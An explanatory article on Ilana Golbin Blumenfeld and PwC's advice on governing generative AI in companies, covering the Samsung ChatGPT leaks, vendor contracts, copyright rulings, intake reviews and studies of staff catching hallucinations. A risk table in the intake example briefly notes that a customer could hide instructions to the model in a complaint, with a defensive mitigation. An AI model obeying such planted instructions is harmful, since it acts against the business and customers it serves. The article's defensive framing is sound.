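# Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld on governing generative AI risk in enterprises

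## Who Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld is and what PwC sells

Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld is a data scientist and a partner at PwC US, the American member of one of the world's four largest accounting networks. Since 2018 she has led PwC's work on responsible AI, its name for practices meant to keep a company's AI use safe, lawful, trusted and useful. Her main subject is AI governance, which covers the rules, roles, reviews and records by which a company decides what AI it uses and how. In 2023 that subject widened to include generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. PwC listed the risks of the new tools for companies that year, and in 2024 she signed an article on how to govern them.

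### From building models to governing them

She built models before she moved into governance. In *Responsible AI* (2021), a March episode of PwC's technology podcast, she said she had specialized in AI and machine learning for about a decade. She was drawn to responsible AI because she was curious about how the systems work, how to explain them, and what unintended consequences they have. AnitaB.org's speaker biography, *Ilana Golbin*, lists her specialties as a director as machine learning and simulation modeling for clients that wanted to launch services or run more efficiently. She was also a visiting lecturer at MIT.

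By 2025 she was a partner. Advertising Week's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a biography for a New York conference that year, has "Partner" in the heading and "Principal" in the text. The two titles are the same rank, since American accounting firms commonly use "principal" for partners who are not certified public accountants. Advertising Week also calls her a practicing data scientist with more than 15 years of experience building and assessing AI for clients and for PwC.

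Her place in the firm also changed. *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists her as a director in the Advisory Emerging Tech Lab, part of the consulting business. The World Economic Forum's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld* still lists her as a director, but in Digital Assurance and Transparency, a group on the auditing side of the firm. Advertising Week also places her in that group.

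Ilana Golbin and Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld are the same person. Sources from before about 2024 mostly use the shorter name, and later ones use the longer. IAPP lists talks from 2021 and 2022 under the longer name, and the World Economic Forum's page on her uses the longer name but has the shorter one in its web address.

### What responsible AI meant before 2023

In 2019, several years before ChatGPT, PwC set out a framework for responsible AI in *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The framework had five dimensions, with governance as the foundation for the rest. Under governance, a company should know who is accountable for an AI application, what controls track its performance, and whether its results are consistent and reproducible. The other four dimensions were ethics and regulation, interpretability and explainability, robustness and security, and bias and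 fairness. PwC acknowledged that no decision is fair to everyone, and advised companies to choose a specific definition of fairness, communicate it clearly and accept the trade-offs.

PwC supported the guide with a survey of around 250 senior executives. Only 25% of businesses already using or trying AI said they would definitely prioritize ethical implications before investing in an AI product. The guide does not name Golbin, although she was already leading the work.

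She did co-write a paper the following year, with Bonduelle, Enkhtur and four others, for PwC and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. *Comprehensive AI governance needed now* opens with an invented accident. A bedridden 92-year-old Japanese farmer tries an exoskeleton that AI helps to balance, falls on the third test and ends up in a nursing home. The engineer had trained the balancing software indoors, on more than 100 young volunteers recovering from injuries, and nobody had checked whether it would work for an old man on wet ground. In a second version, the engineer tests the exoskeleton on the streets where the farmer will walk, adds harder tasks one at a time and warns him about conditions not yet tried. The town's mayor introduces a license for wearers.

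The authors conclude that governance should be proportional, so checks should increase with the severity and probability of harm, the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. They complain that most governance so far came only after an incident.

She was blunter on the 2021 podcast, where she said that building AI responsibly comes down to governance and accountability. That work starts when someone first thinks of a use case, meaning a specific task for AI. At that point the company should ask what could go wrong and what data the system will use, and should send sensitive cases to a stricter review. She also described the three lines of defense, a division of duties long familiar in banking and auditing. One group builds and operates the system, a second reviews it independently, and a third audits whether the company's controls work. She said most of that structure was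 missing in the vast majority of applications, where teams had a clever idea, put a model into production and waited to see what happened.

Golbin Blumenfeld said, "We don't ask ourselves enough, should we build something?" She also disliked the phrase "bias free" because she did not believe anyone could remove bias entirely. She saw a gap between principles and practice. Well over 120 organizations had adopted ethical principles for AI, and many were now trying to work out how to apply them.

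A second interview followed in *Does sci-fi help or hinder AI understanding?*, a podcast episode from EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance. The episode page is undated, but the podcast's feed, Vogel (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, dates it February 24, 2022. That is nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the episode is evidence of what she thought before generative AI reached most offices. According to EqualAI's notes, she explained how she used the same principles inside PwC and when advising clients to gain confidence in AI systems, and why applying them gets complicated. She treated governance as partly a matter of cultural sensitivity, and science fiction as a useful aid to it. The notes are a summary by the podcast's makers and are too brief to show which principles she meant.

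### Why generative AI is harder to govern

Nearly all of this earlier thinking assumed that a system had one job. The examples in PwC's guide were detecting fraud, vetting résumés and loan applications, and making medical diagnoses. Golbin gave similar examples in 2021: software that decides who gets benefits, credit or a job interview, and facial recognition that misidentifies people to the police.

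SiliconANGLE's *PricewaterhouseCoopers announces multiyear $1B investment into generative AI* (2023) described generative AI to business readers as AI that learns from large amounts of data and generates new information when someone asks in ordinary language. It came into companies by a different route, because few build such a system themselves. Most pay for access to a foundation model, usually from an outside developer. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many products run, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was a leading example in the spring of 2023.

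A bank might use a model to predict whether borrowers will repay. Specialists choose the training data. The model takes a fixed set of facts about each applicant and returns a score, which the bank can later check against who repaid. A reviewer knows what the model is for and can test how well it does that before launch.

Suppose the same bank gives every employee a chat assistant. The bank did not choose the assistant's training data and probably cannot inspect it. Employees can paste in anything, including a client's confidential contract. The assistant answers in fluent prose, but one paragraph may be sound and the next may contain a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact. Often no later event, like a missed loan payment, exposes the error. Using the assistant to tidy an email also carries very different risks from using it to summarize a regulation for a customer.

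The review in Golbin's 2021 scheme begins when somebody proposes a use case. When a tool is open to all staff, new uses appear without a proposal, so the company has to create a point for review deliberately or go without one. The second line of defense also has trouble, because it would have to review thousands of small improvised uses instead of one finished model.

In 2021, when cloud vendors were adding tools to check for bias, she doubted that the vendors' definitions of fairness would match those of the companies using the tools, because nobody had told the vendors what the companies wanted. Her concern also applies to generative AI, since a company that rents a foundation model depends much more on an outsider's choices.

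### What PwC sells

On April 26, 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, PwC (2023) announced that its US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years. The plan relied on a partnership with Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI Service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. PwC would build products for clients on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, use generative AI in its own tax, audit and consulting work, and train its 65,000 US staff to use it. Joe Atkinson, then the firm's chief products and technology officer, told Axios that the arrangement would let PwC teach models "in our controlled environment, not in the public space" (*PwC US plans $1 billion AI investment*, 2023). He said many clients were worried about models being taught in the public space.

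PwC also used the announcement to promote its services. It cited its own survey, in which nearly all business leaders said their companies were prioritizing AI, while only 35% of executives said theirs would focus on improving how they govern it. In the next sentence, PwC offered its Responsible AI framework to clients adopting OpenAI's technology. The gap may well be real, but PwC was selling a service to address the gap it had measured.

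PwC calls itself "client zero" because it tries generative AI on its own business before advising others. In Ragan's *How PwC designs new AI tools with feedback from comms*, the firm's communications leader, Megan DiSciullo, said PwC needs firsthand experience to be credible with clients. DiSciullo's department had helped design three tools: one plans campaigns, one adapts text for different channels, and one flags risky wording before the firm's risk staff see a draft. DiSciullo thought communications staff should avoid consumer tools entirely to protect confidentiality, and said 95% of employees had attended optional AI training.

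PwC's own use of AI has kept growing. In October 2025 City AM, a London business newspaper, put the firm's global AI drive at $1.5 billion. PwC's global network reported record revenue of $56.9 billion for the year to June 2025 and nearly 6,000 fewer staff, its first global reduction since 2010. Its chairman cited investment in AI tools. PwC has also been expanding its use of AI in audits, with human oversight (Cohn, 2026, *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*).

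PwC sells two kinds of help with AI risk, one of which is consulting. On its current service page, *Responsible AI*, the firm offers to assess a client's policies and build processes for managing risk. It presents the result as a way to move faster, with "fewer issues, pauses and mistakes", and adds that "conservatism is not an option when the world is moving fast." Golbin's emphasis in 2021 was quite different. She also wanted companies to keep moving quickly, but she asked them to step back first and consider whether to build something at all.

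The other is assurance, in which a reviewer, often an outside firm, examines a system or its controls and tells others whether they can rely on them. PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" on June 3, 2025. Its teams examine a client's governance, data sourcing, monitoring and testing, and the robustness and fairness of its AI systems. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes what is now the main product, an AI Risk Report under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. PwC expects demand from companies that sell AI products to other businesses, and from executives who must answer to boards and regulators.

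PwC called the service the first of its kind, which is generous. A day earlier, Kissin (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte and EY were preparing similar services, and that hundreds of firms in the UK already sold some form of AI assurance. But much of that assurance came from AI developers themselves, which raises doubts about its independence and gives outside auditors an opportunity. The market also had no common standard, so "assurance" could mean anything from light advice to a check against a single law.

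Kissin also reported that Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models change over time and do not always respond in the same way. An auditor who vouched for one could face large liabilities if it failed. PwC UK (2025) said its own service, launched that July, included formal assurance over "relevant AI controls". This is a narrower promise than complete assurance over a model, which can give a wrong answer even when the controls around it are sound. PwC UK also separated the new service from its existing advice on AI risk, which matters because an auditor should not judge controls that its own colleagues designed.

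PwC therefore earns money when companies adopt AI and when they worry about its risks. It would earn neither fee by advising a client to stay out of generative AI, so it benefits from recommending adoption under good governance, whether or not that is right for the client.

### Telling her views from PwC's

Golbin Blumenfeld's name appears on three kinds of material, and they are not equally good evidence of what she thinks.

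Her quoted words are the best evidence of her views. When she says on a podcast that companies rarely ask whether they should build a system, that is her opinion as of that date. But she was speaking as a PwC director, and in the 2021 case on a PwC program, so she was unlikely to criticize the firm's products.

A text she signed shows a position she was willing to support in public, but seldom which ideas were hers. The exoskeleton paper had seven authors and ends by recommending PwC's own framework and toolkit, so its argument for proportional governance is fairly attributed to her and her co-authors together.

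Some pages list her only as a contact. A sales sheet that PwC (2023) prepared with Microsoft gives "Ilana Golbin, Responsible AI Lead" and an email address, next to two colleagues. She is also a contact in PwC's *GenAI Responsible AI Framework*, where the firm promises clients that they will "innovate faster" and make "defensible decisions". These pages are good evidence of what PwC was selling and of her role in selling it. Their claims should be attributed to PwC, because it is unclear how much of the text, if any, she wrote.

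## 2023: the risks PwC listed and the seven actions it advised

PwC set out its early advice on generative AI on two web pages. *What is responsible AI*, on its American site, describes seven risks and seven steps for managing them. *Seven crucial actions for managing AI risks*, on its global site, shortens the risks to one sentence and repeats the steps with small changes. Neither page has a date, but PwC built the global one around a survey from February 2023. Both pages name Golbin Blumenfeld only as a contact, so the advice is PwC's.

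### How each risk arises

Some of the risks come from a company's own use of the tools and others from outsiders who want to harm it. Bias is in the first group, because a model learns from data that contain people's prejudices and can repeat them, as older systems for vetting résumés or loan applications did. PwC thought the risk could be more intense with generative AI, because the model also writes. For example, a biased customer-service assistant can insult a customer in the company's name.

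PwC called foundation models "darker black boxes". A company that uses one does not own it and cannot look inside, so it may never learn why the model gave a particular answer. Some vendors do not disclose whose model their products run on. A bank that buys a chat tool from a software vendor might not notice if the vendor switched models.

An attacker can impersonate an executive without access to the company's systems. The attacker collects the executive's emails, social media posts and video appearances, then uses a model to copy the person's writing style, speech and facial expressions in an email or video that seems to come from the company and asks for sensitive data. In *Managing the risks of generative AI* (2023), a playbook for risk executives, PwC New Zealand called more sophisticated phishing the most immediate threat for security chiefs. It also warned that attackers could manipulate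 a company's own AI into making wrong predictions or refusing service to customers.

The privacy risk is that generative AI may identify people whose names a company has removed from its records. A job title, a town and the date of a hospital visit may each be harmless, but together they can single out one person. Generative AI connects such details across very large amounts of data. PwC gave no example of someone being identified this way.

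Two more risks involved intellectual property. A model may reproduce copyrighted text, images or code in something the company publishes, which could lead to fines, lawsuits and brand damage. Whatever employees type into a model could also enter a database and help competitors. The only other risk listed was hallucination.

### Three leaks at Samsung

Samsung Electronics had shown in March 2023 how easily company data can leak. Jeong (2023) gives the fullest account in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, a report for the Korean magazine Economist Korea. Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On March 11 its semiconductor division lifted the block so that staff could keep up with the technology, and warned them in a notice to be careful and not to enter private information.

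Three employees leaked data in less than 20 days. One hit an error in a program that downloads measurement data from the chip plant, pasted all of its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with another app, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

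Samsung limited each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters of English, which would have stopped anyone from pasting in a whole program but not a password or a key production figure. It also began investigating the employees and told staff that the text was now on an outside server and that the company could not get it back. On May 1 Samsung banned such tools at work. It later described the ban as temporary, and it planned to build its own tools for translation and summaries, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

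It is unclear how much harm the leaks did, and Jeong did not report that any competitor had obtained the code. The risk also depended on how the employees reached the model. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI used text from the ChatGPT website to improve its models. It also reported that OpenAI kept data businesses sent through its API, which connects other software to its models, for 30 days but did not train on it by default. If the employees had used the API, the code would still have left Samsung, but OpenAI would not have trained on it by default. Stored data can also leak even if it is not used for training. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of active paying subscribers.

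### The seven actions

PwC did not say which of its actions answers which risk, but most of the pairings are fairly clear.

| Action | What PwC advised | Risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk-based priorities | Adjust escalation rules so that governance, audit and AI teams give most attention to the greatest risks | All, indirectly |
| Revamp cyber, data and privacy protections | Update protocols against attackers who use AI to infer private data, identify people or break in | Cyber misuse, re-identification |
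| Address opacity risk | Identify systems whose outputs nobody can explain, and consider practices that support fairness, accuracy and compliance | Opacity, bias |
| Equip stakeholders | Teach staff when to use AI and how to check it; give legal and compliance teams skills and software to spot copyright problems | Leakage, copyright, offensive or false output |
| Monitor third parties | Learn which vendors use generative AI, how they manage the risks and what the company's exposure is | Opacity, leakage, copyright |
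| Watch the regulatory landscape | Follow new rules and guidance | Privacy, bias |
| Add automated oversight | Consider software that identifies AI-generated content, verifies it and checks it for bias or privacy violations | Bias, impersonation, privacy, false output |

PwC also divided the work by rank. The board and chief executive set the strategy, and the risk and compliance chiefs run the controls. Technology and security chiefs handle cybersecurity, privacy and performance, while data scientists and business specialists check what the systems produce.

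PwC's remedy for opacity is weak. It told companies to identify unexplainable systems and consider what practices might help. On the US page, it added only that they should "tread carefully when oversight is impossible or impractical," without saying whether that means a small trial, human sign-off on every output or no use at all. PwC omitted this warning from the global page, though it did say there that employees should learn when not to use generative AI. On both pages, the seven actions leave out rejecting a proposed use and Golbin's 2021 question of whether a company should build something at all.

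A company that cannot explain a rented model can partly make up for this by running the model on several hundred of its own past cases and counting the errors. PwC wrote in the New Zealand playbook that assessing a system's risks apart from the context of its use is difficult and ineffectual, which suggests this kind of test. But the test only covers the cases in it, and the company would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

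PwC's advice also covers impersonation poorly. Better protection of internal data does little against an attacker who works from an executive's public speeches, and the company's detection software never scans a fake video sent straight to a customer. PwC could have recommended a simpler safeguard, such as calling back on a known number before acting on an unusual request. In 2019, PwC told companies to choose a definition of fairness and accept the trade-offs, but its 2023 advice on bias was vaguer and mostly suggested that they consider software.

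PwC's remedy for leakage relied heavily on training employees. Samsung had only sent a notice, which is less than training, but the employees who leaked the code were trying to fix and improve it and probably did not think they were disclosing secrets. They also had no approved tool that could safely do the same job. The seven actions do not include providing one, although Samsung eventually did.

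### What the Trust Survey measured

PwC presented the seven actions as urgent because executives did not seem worried enough. For its Trust Survey, PwC (2023) asked 500 US business executives between February 17 and 23, 2023, how their companies were prioritizing efforts to make certain events less likely. A data breach was a high priority for 64%, a cybersecurity incident or ransomware attack for 62%, and "AI algorithm risk or failure" for 48%, the lowest share among the five risks for which PwC published results. On the global page, PwC took this to suggest that many leaders had "yet to grasp the urgency" of generative AI's challenges.

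The survey does not support that conclusion well. The question was about AI algorithms in general and did not mention generative AI. An executive worried about staff pasting secrets into ChatGPT could reasonably have counted that as a data breach. The survey also took place less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and before the Samsung leaks. The gap nearly closes when medium priority is included. 82% gave AI failure a high or medium priority, compared with 85% to 90% for the other four risks. The remaining gap may reflect good judgment, since a company with few AI systems has more to fear from ransomware than from AI failure.

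PwC was more careful in the survey report itself. It called the answers "a positive first step", though only 46% of executives felt very prepared for an AI failure. It also argued that AI should rank as high as data breaches.

In a November press release, PwC (2023) reported evidence that pointed the other way. In a different survey, of 3,800 business and technology leaders, 52% thought generative AI could lead to catastrophic cyberattacks within a year. They were more alarmed than PwC's own cybersecurity specialists, who did not expect such a surge. Because the two surveys asked different people different questions, they cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

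There is better evidence that companies were slow to act. Fortune (2024) reported that only 40% of businesses in PwC's next Trust Survey had a company-wide plan for responsible AI. Many executives may have understood the danger but done little about it.

### Trust by design

PwC's "golden rule" was trust by design, which meant building safeguards into a system from the start "rather than racing to close gaps after systems are up and ..." Mohamed Kande, then PwC's global consulting leader, explained the idea in October 2023 in a Fortune newsletter that PwC sponsored. For generative AI, a company would map where and how it collects, stores, uses and protects data throughout the system's life, and decide who is responsible at each stage. It would also involve the right people early, agree with them on the goals and risks, and train staff to understand the technology.

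Samsung acted in the opposite order. It opened access first, and set the size limit, began the investigations and planned an internal tool only after the leaks.

A company that rents a foundation model can follow the rule only in part, because it can design only what surrounds the model: which data employees may enter, who has access, who checks the output, and what the contract allows the vendor to do. In 2023 PwC gave little detail on contracts, which have since become the main protection against data leaks and copyright claims.

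### Company data in 2026

Business contracts now rule out much of what Samsung feared. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what business customers enter or the answers they receive, and require it to keep both confidential. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* contains a similar promise for the company's business products and API, but customers can opt in to sharing their data for training. Some customers, including those on ChatGPT Enterprise, can also control how long OpenAI keeps their data.

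These promises depend on the type of account. Anthropic's business terms do not apply to its consumer plans, and OpenAI's list of covered products does not include any consumer version of ChatGPT. Neither promise therefore covers source code that an employee pastes into a personal account, regardless of the employer's contract.

Even if a developer promises not to train on a company's data, the data still goes to the developer's servers, where a security failure could expose it. Anthropic may disclose it if a law or court order requires, and will normally notify the customer first. If Anthropic broke its duty of confidentiality, the contract would generally limit damages to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. That could be very little compensation for a manufacturer that had lost a valuable trade secret.

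### Copyright in 2026

PwC's heading for its copyright warning, "Unsafe models, built on theft", mixes up two acts by different parties. A developer copies works when it collects them and trains a model, while a company that uses the model may copy a work when it publishes an output that reproduces it. Most of the major decisions so far are about developers.

American judges have disagreed about whether training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarized the main rulings in July. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training a language model was fair use but that building a general library from pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use but ruled for Meta because the authors had not made the necessary case. IPWatchdog's *Copyright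 and AI Collide* (2025) pointed out that neither decision binds other courts.

The Third Circuit appeals court has since ruled against ROSS, a defunct legal research startup, in a dispute over Westlaw's content. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

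Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers only Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the books up to August 25, 2025. Authors can still sue over outputs, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that three law firms and a class member had filed appeals by early September. Plaintiffs also keep filing new suits. Harfield (2026) counted eight in November 2026 alone in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, an article for a rights-holders' group.

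None of these rulings settles whether a business is liable for publishing an infringing output. The business would not owe damages for the pirated library, because it did not build it. But under American law a company can infringe copyright without knowing it, so "the model wrote it" is not a defense. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Britain's High Court held the developer Stability AI, rather than its users, responsible for trademark infringement in its model's images. That ruling is somewhat reassuring for users, but it covers only trademarks in Britain.

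Companies now rely partly on indemnities, in which the developer agrees to defend a customer against a claim and pay the damages. Anthropic announced one for business customers in December 2023 (Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*). PwC did not mention indemnities in its seven actions, though a company that monitored its vendors' terms would have come across them.

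The current version covers claims over both training data and outputs, but only for paid use that follows the contract. Anthropic will not pay to the extent that a claim arises from material the customer supplied, changes the customer made to an output, or a use the customer should have known was infringing. It also excludes trademark claims over outputs used in trade, so a company that puts a generated logo on its packaging carries that risk itself. The exclusion for changes is awkward for companies that follow PwC's advice to treat outputs as first drafts and modify them. They would benefit from keeping the original output to show whether a disputed passage came from the model or from their own editor.

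## 2024: advice on governance and on training staff to catch false answers

*Good governance for AI*, by Jennifer Kosar, Rohan Sen and Ilana Golbin of PwC, starts with the decision whether to use generative AI for a particular job, which PwC's seven actions of 2023 gave little help with. Kosar led PwC's Trust and Transparency Solutions, Sen was a principal for data risk and responsible AI, and Golbin signed as director and responsible AI lead. The article probably dates from 2024, since Golbin was a partner by 2025, but the month is uncertain because neither PwC's page nor a reprint by a New York chamber of commerce gives a date.

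### The five insights

The authors offer five "insights" for risk professionals. The first is governance at intake, which means assessing a proposed use case for suitability, feasibility, complexity and risk before work on it starts. A team with technology, business and risk experience makes this assessment, using the same methods across the company. One reason for it is that many use cases proposed for generative AI are better suited to another tool.

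They cite only their experience at PwC and with clients, without examples or numbers, but the claim is plausible. A sales forecast usually needs a statistical model whose errors the company can measure, and sorting invoices by amount needs only a fixed rule. Today's models can write and run the code for a forecast, so they can do more of these jobs than they could in 2024, but a fixed rule is still cheaper and gives the same answer every time. The advice partly returns to Golbin's 2021 question of whether a company should build something at all, although the authors suggest choosing a different tool and never mention dropping the idea.

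The second insight is that generative AI needs wider governance than older AI, because it has many uses and many users, and because vendors build it into everyday software. Governance therefore has to cover procurement, vendor management, security, privacy, data and compliance.

The third insight is that a company should have a risk taxonomy, a standard list of risk categories, to give its many departments a common vocabulary. PwC's has six areas: AI models, data, systems and infrastructure, users, legal and compliance, and process impact. The fourth insight is that good governance advances a company's AI strategy and prevents delays. The fifth is that software can help with governance, but people should make the big decisions. Staff may need coaching, clear roles, updated codes of conduct and a way to report new risks.

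### One proposal at intake

Suppose a furniture retailer's service department proposes a tool that drafts replies to customer complaints. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

The retailer receives 1,000 complaints a week. In 600 of them, the customer only asks where a late delivery is. Ordinary software can look up the order and fill in a template, so generative AI is unsuitable for those. The other 400 describe broken parts, wrong colors or several problems at once, and a language model suits them well. The project is feasible because the retailer has kept years of past replies, but the team finds two conflicting versions of the refund policy and asks the department to settle on one. Complexity is moderate because the tool must read order records but never change them. The team assesses risk by going through the six areas.

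| Area | What it covers | Problem with the complaints tool | Condition the team sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Training, development, performance | The model may invent a refund rule | Test it on 300 old complaints first |
| Data | Collection, processing, storage, management, use | Complaints contain addresses and sometimes details of injuries | Strip out personal details the model does not need |
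| Systems and infrastructure | Operation within the wider software environment, including cybersecurity | A customer could hide instructions to the model in a complaint | Let the tool read only the order in question |
| Users | Unintentional misuse, malicious actions, cyberattacks | Busy staff may send drafts unread | Show the order record beside each draft, and have staff send every reply |
| Legal and compliance | Laws, rules and regulations, including privacy | A reply may promise money the retailer does not owe | Staff write replies about injuries and legal threats themselves |
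| Process impact | Effects on existing workflows | Staff who no longer write replies may stop noticing recurring faults | Send a weekly count of faults by product to the buyers |

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false answers.

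The team approves template software for the 600 delivery questions and a three-month trial of the drafting tool for the rest. It will stop the trial if more than 2% of the replies sent contain a wrong amount or rule.

The retailer had to set that limit itself, because the article has no scoring method, no thresholds and no rule on who makes the final decision. The six areas also overlap. For example, if an invented refund rule reaches a customer, the model performed badly, an employee missed the error and the retailer has a legal problem. Two reviewers could record the same incident under different areas, which would defeat the authors' aim of consistent, repeatable decisions unless the retailer also sets a rule for such cases.

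### Whether governance speeds projects up

Kosar and her co-authors describe a "sweet spot" in which governance neither holds the business back nor leaves it too exposed. They argue that a company that finds problems early will not have to halt a project later and take it apart, for example when a new regulation arrives. This is reasonable, but they give no project times, comparisons between companies or figures for how long a review takes.

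Whether reviews save time depends on how often projects go wrong. Suppose a review takes two weeks, a late repair takes 20 weeks, and reviews prevent half of the repairs. Each review then saves time on average only if more than one project in five would otherwise have needed a repair. For 50 proposals, the reviews add 100 weeks of waiting. If a half-day check is enough for 40 of them and only ten get the full review, the total falls to 24 weeks. In 2021, Golbin similarly recommended a stricter review only for sensitive cases. A review that doesn't save time can still be worth doing for the harm it prevents.

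Later publications repeat the claim without measuring it. The foreword to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) predicts that secure AI frameworks will let companies move faster "in the longer term", which leaves room for a slower start. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) suggests that the lack of a formal approach to AI risk may hold companies back from wider adoption, and cites the firm's own finding that responsible AI "correlates to stronger financial performance". The causation could easily run the other way, since profitable companies can afford more governance. A company could test the claim on itself by recording when each project was proposed, approved and launched, and how much rework it needed.

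### The Fortune interview

In the complaints example, much depends on whether employees notice that a draft is wrong. Estrada (2024) interviewed Golbin Blumenfeld about this problem in *How proper training for employees can help stem AI hallucinations*, which Fortune published on July 18.

Language models hallucinate because they write by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in their training text. Lazzaro (2023), in *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem has companies contemplating*, explained that the output fits these patterns whether or not it is true. If most shops in the training text accept returns for 30 days, the model may tell a customer "30 days" even though the shop it is answering for allows 14. The linguist Emily Bender said in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was more hopeful in Estrada's article. He said models produce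 probable sentences that are not always true, but he saw progress when users supply the relevant information in the prompt.

Golbin Blumenfeld told Estrada that everyone in an organization needs "a baseline set of training." Before a company introduces something like ChatGPT, its employees should know how they will use it, where it fits into their daily work and how to make decisions based on it. They should also know what prompts to write and how a bad output differs from a good one. Without that knowledge, she said, it is very difficult to assess whether the technology does what the company expects once many people use it.

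Employees need the answers, but only their employer can supply most of them. A service agent, for example, cannot decide alone whether a draft reply counts as advice or as company policy. PwC had found that some of its own staff did not know how to interact with a model, so it gave them a prompt template. Golbin Blumenfeld compared the template to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story.

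She also said most companies had stopped trying to block every website with generative AI because it had become a "giant game of Whac-A-Mole". Before ChatGPT, she said, she mostly had to explain to people what AI could do for them, but now "everyone wants it." PwC had a commercial interest in that demand. In May 2024 it had become the largest user and first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations.

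### How often models are wrong

Published error rates vary widely with the model and the test. Computerworld's *Do you trust AI?* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini hallucinated 41% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and 79% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4.5 did better on SimpleQA, at 37.1%.

Much stronger models have replaced both, and a test of difficult trivia is a poor guide to office work. A model given the retailer's refund policy should do far better than one answering from memory. The retailer would learn more from its 300 old complaints than from any published rate.

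### Whether trained people catch the errors

The most direct evidence comes from a study of doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in 2025 who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

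Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Twenty hours of training, far more than most office workers will get, did not fully protect the physicians. But the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Part of the gap may also come from losing good advice on three cases, because the comparison group had correct recommendations rather than none.

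In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all participants had received AI training. Among the 58 who finished, those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The researchers took this as support for AI education, but because both groups had been trained, the difference shows the benefit of the model, not the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so human review can lower accuracy when the model is better than the reviewer.

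In an experiment closer to PwC's own work, researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a brief overview of how to write prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results. On product-innovation work, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. The researchers also set a brand-strategy case in which GPT-4 tended to miss the decisive clues, which were in interview notes. On that case, 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the overview.

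GPT-4 is long out of date, and the overview was short. Still, the result raises doubts about PwC's prompt template, since knowing how to prompt a model is a different skill from noticing that its answer is wrong.

Training has worked better when it covered specific weaknesses. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. A general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a brief workshop improved how school students handled a language model in a science task. The study took place in one school, did not assign students individually at random, and tested them only two days later.

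The question of how to tell a bad output from a good one therefore has the best support of those in Golbin Blumenfeld's interview. An employer can answer it with examples from its own work. Showing the retailer's staff ten drafts in which the model applied the wrong refund period, for instance, would help more than telling them to be careful.

PwC has since introduced a practice it calls "The Pause", in which employees stop and question an AI's output before relying on it. Its HR chief told HR Grapevine (*PwC's HR chief urges staff to question AI outputs during decision-making*) that teams now test assumptions more consistently, but gave no figures. In July 2026, The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* covered PwC reports with made-up sources.

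### Fluent answers and automation bias

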